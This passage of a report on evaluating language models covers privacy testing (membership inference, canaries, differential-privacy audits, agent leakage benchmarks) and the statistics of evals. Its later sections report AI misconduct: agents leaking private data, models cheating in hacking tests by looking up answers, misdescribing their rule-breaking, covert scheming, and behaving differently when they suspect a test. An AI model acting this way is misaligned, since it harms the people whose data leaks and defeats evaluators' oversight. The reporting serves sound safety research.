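The argument seems right about outsiders and ordinary text, at least where the test is the only evidence. It is weaker against a provider or an evaluator who has the training data, because the obstacle in premise 3 is then only cost, and they could retrain a smaller model without the text. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference for laboratory tests of privacy defences, where researchers control the training data. They also accept long verbatim extraction as proof that a text was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by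 chance.

### Planted records and exposure

An author can supply the missing comparison by planting a random record, often called a *canary*, before publication. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If the site later suspects a developer of training on an article, it has the model score all possible numbers and checks where the real one ranks.

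If the model has never trained on the number or on anything influenced by it, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. With |X| possible numbers, the chance that it ranks in the top k is at most k/|X|. For nine-digit numbers, a test that requires a rank in the top 1,000 has a false positive rate of at most one in a million. The site can calculate this without knowing anything about the training set.

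Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced this kind of ranking in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), where they turned the rank into a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible records) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A nine-digit number that ranks first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, one that ranks 1,000th has about 20, and one in the middle has 1. Each extra point halves the probability of ranking that high by chance.

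The method can't help someone whose address is already online, because nobody chose that address at random from a list kept for comparison. The planted string must also be meaningless enough that nobody quotes it. A developer that cleans its data may delete such strings, and a string that appears only once may leave too little trace to detect. A low exposure is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the articles.

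Zhang and colleagues also consider watermarking a sound method. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on the publisher's text picks up the same preference, which a tester with the key can detect even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

### Differential privacy

All these tests look for leaks after training. With *differential privacy*, the developer instead limits in advance how much any one record can affect the result. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

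Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record would have no effect, and a model trained this way could learn nothing from its data.

Developers usually achieve this by capping how far any one record can move the model's weights in each training step, then adding random noise large enough to hide a contribution of that size. More noise gives a smaller ε but a less capable model.

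The definition limits how well any membership test can perform, including tests not yet invented. Let S be the set of models for which a test outputs "member". The probability that the trained model is in S is the test's true positive rate if the record was in the data and its false positive rate if it wasn't, so the true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. The table shows the resulting limits when δ is negligible. The last column gives the highest confidence someone could reach starting from even odds.

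| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | Belief in membership can rise from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4.6 | about 100 | 10% | 99% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ε = 8, the guarantee by itself excludes almost nothing, although real attacks usually do much worse than the ceiling.

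### Auditing the guarantee

A mathematical proof covers the training process on paper, and a programming error can break it in practice. An auditor can check by turning the same inequality around:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates of the auditor's test. If the test identifies 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(100), or about 4.6. If the developer had promised ε = 2, there would have to be a mistake in the proof or the code. A real audit uses the lower confidence limit for TPR and the upper limit for FPR, which gives a smaller lower bound on ε.

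The audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so it can refute a developer's guarantee but can't confirm it. If the developer promised an ε of at most 2 and the audit finds that it is at least 0.5, the true value may be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, or higher if the test was weak.

In the traditional version, the auditor trains the model many times, with and without a planted record. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to do it with a single model. Suppose the online shop is about to fine-tune a model on customer messages. The auditor writes 1,000 invented messages, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and trains the model once. The auditor then scores all 1,000 messages and guesses which were included, skipping any that seem too uncertain.

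If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess has a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of being right, whatever method the auditor uses. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, this suggests an ε of about ln(9), or 2.2, with a lower bound of about 1.6 after allowing for chance. If the shop's software was supposed to guarantee ε = 1, the shop should find out why the lower bound is higher before using the model.

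Audits of language models used to give very low bounds, partly because the planted records were poorly chosen. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed records that are easier to detect. On a small Qwen model fine-tuned without privacy protection, their test caught 49.6% of the planted records at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.2% for earlier designs. For a model trained with a promised ε of 4, the audit found an ε of about 1. This is progress, but the gap between the two values is still wide enough for an error to go unnoticed. Results from easily detected records also reflect the worst case more than the risk to an ordinary customer's message.

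### VaultGemma and the unit of protection

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google stated a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under this guarantee, a membership test with a false positive rate of 0.1% should identify no more than about 0.74% of members. Google also ran the standard extraction test and detected no memorisation. The protection made the model less capable, and in Google's own comparison it was roughly level with unprotected models from about five years earlier.

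The "record" in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, not a person or a document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. The guarantee applies in full to an address that appears in only one sequence, but if the address appears in five, the limit for all five together is ε = 10, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000. A person whose details appear in many web directories or throughout a long court judgment therefore gets far less protection than the headline figure suggests.

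Google could have chosen the person as the unit, but that requires knowing which texts belong to whom, and web pages are rarely labelled that way. The shop has customer accounts, so it could group messages by account and limit the effect of each customer's whole history. It would have to do this even if it built on VaultGemma, because Google's guarantee doesn't cover data that someone else adds in fine-tuning.

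Outsiders can't easily check the guarantee either. They can run membership tests on the published weights, but they couldn't plant records before Google trained the model.

### PANAME

In June 2025, French public bodies began PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a shared software library, at least partly open source, for testing what models reveal about their training data. According to Clubic's *La CNIL et l'ANSSI s'unissent pour traquer ce que l'IA retient*, the data-protection regulator CNIL leads the project and handles legal questions, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, and the government's digital expertise centre PEReN writes the software. A research project led by the computer science institute Inria provides scientific direction.

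CNIL's reason for building the library is that research code is scattered and hard to use in a company, while companies increasingly need test results to argue that a model is anonymous under data-protection law. In CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, the partners invited organisations from across the EU to test their own models for free. The application form lists membership inference alongside attempts to reconstruct records or infer personal attributes. It also asks whether applicants can supply comparison models. The strongest tests need these models, but few users of a large language model could afford to train them.

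The partners planned a launch workshop for 13 April 2026, followed by a first round of tests and possibly a second with the most active participants. They also planned to publish the library during 2026, but there was no public sign of a release by early December. The tests may process personal data, so the call requires participants to work in a secure environment and restrict access. It also forbids them from basing any decision about an individual on the results.

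## Does a model keep personal information to itself when it is in use?

Extraction and membership tests concern training data, but an assistant can also reveal information it has just read. Tests for this kind of leak usually involve no attacker, unlike tests for prompt injection. A user requests an ordinary task, and the tester checks whether the model reveals too much personal information to the recipient.

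### When a flow of information is wrong

Few facts are secret from everybody. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that people who call something secret usually mean that it is secret from somebody in particular. A tester therefore has to consider who receives a secret as well as how often a model reveals it. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about) and type, and by the conditions under which it is passed on.

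Suppose Ana has epilepsy, and her assistant knows this from an earlier chat. The assistant is the sender in each of these cases:

| Recipient | Subject | Information | Conditions | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's new doctor | Ana | Her epilepsy | Ana wants treatment | Yes |
| Ana's employer | Ana | Her epilepsy | Ana wants Tuesday off | No |
| Ana's employer | Ana | She will be away on Tuesday | Ana wants Tuesday off | Yes |
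| Ana's employer | Ana | Her epilepsy | Ana has asked the assistant to request changes at work because of it | Yes |

A filter that blocked the word "epilepsy" would stop the second message, but also the first and the fourth.

Whether an assistant should share information can also depend on where it found it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of John, who is talking to other companies about a new job. The assistant should not mention these talks to his manager if it found them in his private calendar, but it may if they come from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended.

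To test this, the tester puts a fact that the task requires next to one that the recipient should not get. Ana's mailbox might contain a hospital letter with both her diagnosis and the date of her appointment. The tester asks the assistant to request that day off, without mentioning the diagnosis, and then grades whether the message gives the date and whether it reveals the diagnosis. Both grades are necessary because an assistant could avoid revealing the diagnosis by writing nothing.

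### What models say and what they do

ConfAIde, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, has four levels of difficulty. At the first, a model only rates how sensitive a type of information is. At the fourth, it reads the transcript of a meeting in which three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party, before the colleague joins. The model must then write a summary for everyone that includes the public business and leaves out the secret. At this level, GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although both were instructed to protect privacy. The test used only 20 transcripts, and Mireshghallah and colleagues searched for exact words to detect leaks, so they would have missed a paraphrased secret.

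PrivacyLens compares a model's judgement with its behaviour. Its 493 cases come from US regulations, privacy research and paid volunteers. For each case, the researchers prepared a record of an agent's work up to its final message. They asked the model whether sharing the private information would be acceptable, and separately had it write that message. GPT-4 gave the right answer 97.57% of the time but leaked the information in 26.37% of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet was right 99.80% of the time and leaked the information in 38.34% of its messages. An instruction to protect privacy lowered GPT-4's leakage by less than two percentage points.

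However, the right answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to all sharing would have scored 100%. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the models could tell proper sharing from improper sharing. The leaks are better evidence, although every model except GPT-4 was finishing work that a GPT-4 agent had started.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole tasks, using working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. In one of the 246 tasks, the agent has to comment on a colleague's code after reading a chat that also mentions someone's upcoming absence. A program checks whether the agent did the task, and a judge model checks whether the agent used any irrelevant private information.

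GPT-4o leaked personal information in 36.2% of the tasks. When its instructions explained what to leave out and gave worked examples, the leak rate fell to 8.5%, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. Leaks occurred mainly in tasks with long texts. In 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, at least one model leaked information, compared with only one of the 26 tasks that involved adding a product to a wish list.

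AgentDAM also reports that asking models about privacy makes them look much safer than they are, but the table behind this claim appears to list task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the main results, the claim holds for GPT-4o, which scored 91.5% when asked about privacy and 63.8% when carrying out tasks. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same both ways, and the two Llama models scored higher when carrying out tasks.

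### Assistants with long memories

An assistant that remembers months of conversation can leak far more personal information. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests for such leaks using ten invented people, with an average of 147 remembered facts and about 46 tasks per person, such as writing to a landlord or a bank. Each task requires some facts, while others would be inappropriate to share. Which facts are appropriate varies by task, so a model cannot pass by treating certain facts as always private.

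The violation score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it should not have, across all the tasks with five attempts at each. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that it included:

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The first column is a worst case over more than 200 messages per person, and the second is an average for a single message. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each. A user who sends one message therefore runs a much smaller risk than the table suggests, but someone who relies on the assistant for a year may run a larger one.

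Many of the failures involved details that were related to the task but not needed for it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. Other failures were stranger, such as a message to a landlord about a lease that disclosed the suspension of the tenant's nursing licence.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises CIMemories because many of its memories make sense only together, and because much of the released data has empty labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some labels may be empty on purpose, since the CIMemories researchers left a fact unlabelled wherever it was debatable whether to share it.

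*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turned the same profiles into 4,410 conversations between two AI agents. Leakage was up to three times higher after six turns than after one. Reasoning at length before answering made the Qwen models leak slightly more, but it reduced violations in CIMemories. The two studies used different model sizes and conversation lengths, so it is unclear whether reasoning helps.

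A model can also use a memory that is merely irrelevant to the question. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models sets of memories about a user, along with questions about an unrelated part of the user's life. For the median model, the irrelevant memories influenced the answer in 53% of the 200 cases. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so this figure is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary chats. The answers go to the user, who already knows the facts, so the harm comes mostly from worse advice or from the user forwarding the answer.

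### Agents in the office

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested recent agents on 936 tasks in 11 simulated applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for a summary of the job candidates for an engineering manager. The documents include a note about one candidate's criminal record, which the manager is not supposed to see. The table gives results for five of the 12 agents. Each combines a model with a framework, the software that connects it to its tools:

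| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Changing only the framework raised Claude Opus 5's leakage by 11 points, so a result for one agent does not apply to another product that uses the same model.

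These rates are far higher than an office should expect, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had already leaked information, and they reworded the requests to encourage oversharing. The request about the candidates was for a "complete and precise" email in the documents' own wording, and a hurried human assistant might well have copied the note too. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates, although selecting tasks with one OpenAI model may have made related models look worse.

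Even a small leak rate adds up when an agent does one task after another. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 986 sequences averaging six tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Six models got through 68.1% to 89.5% of the single tasks without a leak, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of the whole sequences. If leaks were independent, those single-task rates would give about 10% to 51% for a sequence of six tasks. The measured range is close to this, so the results don't suggest that the models get much worse as a sequence goes on.

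### What commercial products remember

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the memories or documents. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) instead examined what five commercial products store. In June and July 2026, they opened accounts for two invented people and mentioned up to 83 kinds of personal detail in ordinary conversation, without asking the products to remember anything. They chose unusual details so that a correct answer later was unlikely to be a guess.

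They then compared the list of memories that each product shows its user with what the product revealed when asked specific questions. On average, the questions uncovered 21 percentage points more. ChatGPT's visible list contained 39.8% of the details, but the list and the questions together showed that it had stored at least 80.7%. A user who reads the list to decide what to delete may therefore miss much of what is stored.

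Next, the researchers deleted all the memories and chats and asked again. The table shows how often four of the products still gave the right detail:

| Product | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Copilot's result was inconsistent. When the earlier conversations had included pasted text with words such as "remember", deletion cut its rate from 33.3% to 1.9%. The test used only two invented people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but ChatGPT's rate stayed above 25% in both versions. Testers of any product with a memory should repeat the questions after deletion, because a cleared list doesn't show that the information is gone.

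### Guessing from harmless text and photographs

A model can also work out facts that nobody has told it. Suppose someone writes, "Last A-level exam today, and then they cancelled the ferry home." The message contains no name or number, but its author is probably about 18 and studying in Britain, and may live on an island. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues found that language models can infer attributes such as location and income from seemingly harmless text.

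Testing whether a model can infer personal details from someone's writing requires texts whose authors' details are known, a rule for how close a guess must be, such as within five years of the true age, and a baseline. If 60 of 100 authors live in London, a model that always answers "London" is right 60% of the time without reading the texts. A score well above the baseline shows that the model can profile people, but a product that uses the model might still refuse to do so, which needs a separate test.

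For photographs, the tester can use pictures taken at known places, remove the location data stored in the files, and measure how far each of the model's guesses is from the true location. The share of guesses within a set distance is more useful than the average error, because one guess on the wrong continent can make the average large even if nine others found the right street. The tester should set that distance according to the harm a correct guess could do. Naming the right city is harmless for most holiday pictures, but finding the right street from a picture of someone's front garden could help a stalker. The pictures should also be new, or the model may recognise one from its training data.

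Filters for names and numbers miss these leaks because they look for recognisable formats. Staab and colleagues describe messages that leave out the protected fact but give the recipient enough context to work it out. Whether such a message leaks the fact depends on what the recipient already knows, which a filter can't determine from the text. Testers can catch some of these leaks by having a second model guess the fact, as Huang and colleagues did in their hotel booking example.

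Agents also leak information more often when it has no recognisable format. In AgentCIScope, they leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time on average and US social security numbers 29.4%, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. A test that used only card numbers would greatly understate how often agents leak personal information.

### Whose norms, and whose lives?

People and cultures differ on what is private. PrivacyLens covers only US norms, and *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, warns that its labels may not suit other cultures, organisations or users. CIMemories and AgentCIScope try to avoid disputes by having a model play three people, one protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one relaxed, and labelling a fact as private only if all three agree.

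Requiring all three roles to agree makes the labels more cautious, but one model playing every role may bring the same assumptions to each. A human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of a sample of AgentCIScope's labels for private facts. The disagreements were reasonable. For example, the reviewer thought that a hotel could use some of a guest's preferences to improve its service. Requiring agreement also removes borderline cases, so these benchmarks can show that a model makes obvious mistakes but not how well it handles harder judgments. A company could have people from its own market label the scenarios, and give the model the customer's stated wishes where opinions differ.

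The tests' use of invented people is a bigger weakness than their norms. Real users contradict themselves, mention things in passing and have duller lives than the people in CIMemories, each of whom gets three major events such as a divorce or a promotion. But with invented people, the tester knows every fact and exposes nobody. It is hard to infer leak rates for real users from these tests, but fairer to compare two models on the same invented mailbox. A company could check whether the rates hold for real users by having consenting employees review a sample of the assistant's messages about them before they go out.

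### Privacy and usefulness

Benchmark designers have several ways to stop an unhelpful model from scoring well on privacy. Shao and colleagues also calculate the leak rate for only the messages that completed the task. This raised the rate from 24.1% to 33.4% for Zephyr, a small model that often failed its tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues include 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using its memories.

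Models that share more of the information a task needs also tend to leak more. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, found a moderate correlation (0.40) between the two, but some models don't fit the pattern. In CIMemories, GPT-5 both leaked less and included more necessary facts than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 5 completed about as many of AgentCIScope's tasks as agents that leaked more than twice as often. The tasks can all be completed without a leak, so oversharing in these tests is a fault in the agents.

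Prompts don't reliably stop a model from sharing personal information. Worked examples helped in AgentDAM, but stricter wording in CIMemories made GPT-5 withhold necessary facts as well as private ones, and a basic privacy instruction changed the single-task results in *PrivacyFlow* by at most 3.2 points. Training may work better. In *It Takes Two* (2026), it kept a small model's violations on CIMemories below 5%, compared with about 26% for the same model without this training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it share memories in the wrong setting. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the privacy tests afterwards, even if the training data contained nothing private.

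*PrivacyFlow*'s defence plans each disclosure before the agent acts, considers what the recipient could infer, and can ask the user when it is unsure. It raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points. Asking can let the agent complete more tasks with permission, but the user then has to do some of the work. An agent that asked Ana about every sentence would leak very little but save her no time, so evaluators should also count the questions an agent asks.

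## How far can the numbers be trusted?

Every leak rate and attack success rate is an estimate. The tester tries a limited number of cases in an artificial setting, and a program often grades the results. The European Commission's Code of Practice sets three standards for such estimates:

- **Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and free of mistakes in method.
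- **External validity** means that the results are a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

Providers that sign the Code commit to meeting all three standards in their full risk assessments of systemic-risk models, but not in the lighter checks they run along the way. The standards work just as well for judging other tests of robustness and privacy.

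### Sampling error

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests, for example by looking up the answer online. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Another 475 runs would probably have given a slightly different figure. For a share p of n independent trials, the typical size of this chance variation is the *standard error*:

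standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error here is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so here it runs from 11.0% to 17.2%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 12.6% of its runs, a difference of 1.5 points between the two models. If it also had 475 runs, the interval for that difference is −2.8 to 5.8 points, so the test can't show which model breaks the rules more often.

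The formula assumes that every trial adds new information, which is often false. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong at once. Miller therefore adds a term for related questions:

grouped error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

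Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If the questions in a group always stand or fall together, each group counts as a single question. If they are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. The correction made a large difference on two of three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error (points) | Grouped error (points) |
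|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Robustness and privacy tests contain many groups of related items, such as rewordings of one question, repeated attempts at one goal, and tasks about one invented person. CIMemories, the test of assistants with long memories, has hundreds of tasks but only ten people, so its results are less certain than they would be with as many unrelated tasks.

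Comparing two models question by question on the same test gives a more precise result than comparing their averages. Suppose Model A fails 60 of 1,000 questions and Model B fails 80. If the tester treats these as two separate samples, the difference is 2 percentage points, give or take 2.2, and could be chance. But if 50 of the failed questions are the same for both models, A alone fails another 10 and B alone another 30. Comparing question by question then gives a difference of 2 points, give or take 1.2, which is unlikely to be chance. Miller recommends this method because different models tend to do badly on the same questions.

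The fewer questions a test has, the larger a difference must be for the test to detect it reliably. Under Miller's example assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference. With 246 questions, the number of tasks in AgentDAM, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 6 points.

Asking each question several times also helps. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Beyond ten, only adding questions helps much. Miller advises against making the model's output less random just to get steadier scores, because this can change the score and make results vary more from question to question.

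### When a test finds no failures

When a test finds no failures (p = 0), the standard error formula gives an error of zero, as if the result were exact. A better approach is to work out how high the true failure rate could be before finding no failures would be surprising.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% at p = 1%. Seeing no failures in 300 trials rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not rates just below that. At such a rate, the shop's assistant could still fail nearly 1,000 times in 100,000 messages. For n trials without a failure the limit is roughly 3/n, so a tester needs about 3,000 of them to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is under 0.1%.

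Related trials weaken the result here too. Suppose the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 goals, and attempts at the same goal always have the same outcome. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the traffic the product will get, so it doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker.

### Judge models

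A judge model reads a request, the tested model's answer and a set of grading instructions, then gives the answer a label or score. It can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but its mistakes become part of the result.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that many graders had counted useless answers as successful attacks. One earlier study reported that GPT-4 answered 43% of forbidden requests once they were translated into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 did often answer, but its answers could be too vague to help anyone. Souly and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on a model that rarely refuses anything, and many of them made its answers worse, so a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals can also make the model less able to carry out the request.

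The StrongREJECT grader checks whether the model refused and, if it didn't, rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets the average of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores agreed with human graders better than the earlier methods did. But a convincing answer can be wrong, and a judge without expert knowledge may miss the error.

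A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. The judge's *sensitivity* is its true positive rate, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it correctly labels harmless. The rate that the judge reports combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

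If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 10% of answers harmful, the estimated true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are harmful, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 941 harmless ones, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity is 93%, the true rate is 3.6%, and if it is 97%, the true rate is 8.0%. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within 2 points takes about 450 human-labelled harmless answers. If the judge flags 4% of answers, the formula gives a negative number, because false alarms alone should produce a rate of 5%. The tester can then conclude only that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure, or that the judge behaves differently on these answers than on the labelled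 ones.

Testers should measure the judge's errors separately for each model they compare, because a judge may misjudge responses written in one model's style more often than those in another's. Such differences are one reason published attack success rates are often not comparable.

AISI used an automated monitor to count rule-breaking in its hacking tests. Researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many known cases it missed. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. That is reasonable if false alarms are now rare, but many false alarms could make the rates too high.

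The tested models' assessments of their own conduct are unreliable. The Decoder reports that when AISI asked models about their rule-breaking, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the transcripts can reveal faults in the test. A configuration mistake made one hacking task impossible, so a tester who looked only at the score could have mistaken the failure for a lack of skill.

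### Test items in the training data

A benchmark loses much of its value once its items get into a model's training data, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a test's questions without having seen them before, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 100% on that fifth and 70% on the rest, for a total of 76%. Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is in a jailbreak test.

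Translations, paraphrases and worked solutions in the training data can have the same effect as the exact questions, and a search for identical text won't find them. A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Of the five models in AISI's study, GPT-5.6 Sol relied most on searching for solutions online. Testers can check for this by recording every page the model opens.

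Many benchmark makers put a *canary string*, a unique random marker, in each file so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. The Code lists respecting these markers as one sign of internal validity. Canary strings help only if developers look for them, and anyone who copies a question to another website may omit the marker.

A tester can check for contamination by writing new questions to the same specification and comparing the scores. The new questions may be harder, which would also lower scores, so it helps to include an older model whose training ended before the benchmark was published. Suppose the old model scores 60% on the original questions and 58% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 90% and 75%. Difficulty seems to explain about 2 points of the recent model's 15-point drop, and contamination plausibly explains much of the rest.

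### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A precise and uncontaminated test can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half set out to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Benchmarks with these flaws may still be useful, but a higher score on one is weak evidence that a model has more of the quality named in the benchmark's title.

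"Privacy" can cover both a model's judgements about sharing information and its actual behaviour, and some models did better on judgement than on behaviour.

Some safety scores mostly reflect general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined many models' results on ordinary ability tests into one score per model, using the weighted average that best captures the differences between models, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on several benchmarks of truthfulness, ethics and resistance to misleading text closely tracked general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks tracked it much less closely, which fits AISI's finding that ability is a weak predictor of jailbreak resistance.

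Ren and colleagues worry that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. But a benchmark isn't wrong just because more capable models do better on it. A shop whose customers misspell their questions benefits from a model that understands them, whatever the reason. The correlation between ability and score matters more when the score is supposed to show that a particular safety method works. Testers should then compare models of similar ability, or the same model with and without the method.

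Reporting how much a model's score changes, as well as the score itself, also helps to separate robustness from ability. Suppose one model scores 95% on clean questions and 88% on misspelt ones, while another scores 70% and 68%. The first is better for the shop's customers, but misspelling lowers its score by 7 points, compared with 2 for the second.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested and acts differently as a result, its test results are less likely to hold outside the test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure comes from a single test and does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated.

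Anthropic's figure for the same model measures something different. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then rated whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether that influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

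OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Extra training cut these from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3. But covert actions increased when the researchers removed mentions of a test from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added such mentions, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

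A later study found the opposite pattern. In November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with roughly matching cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

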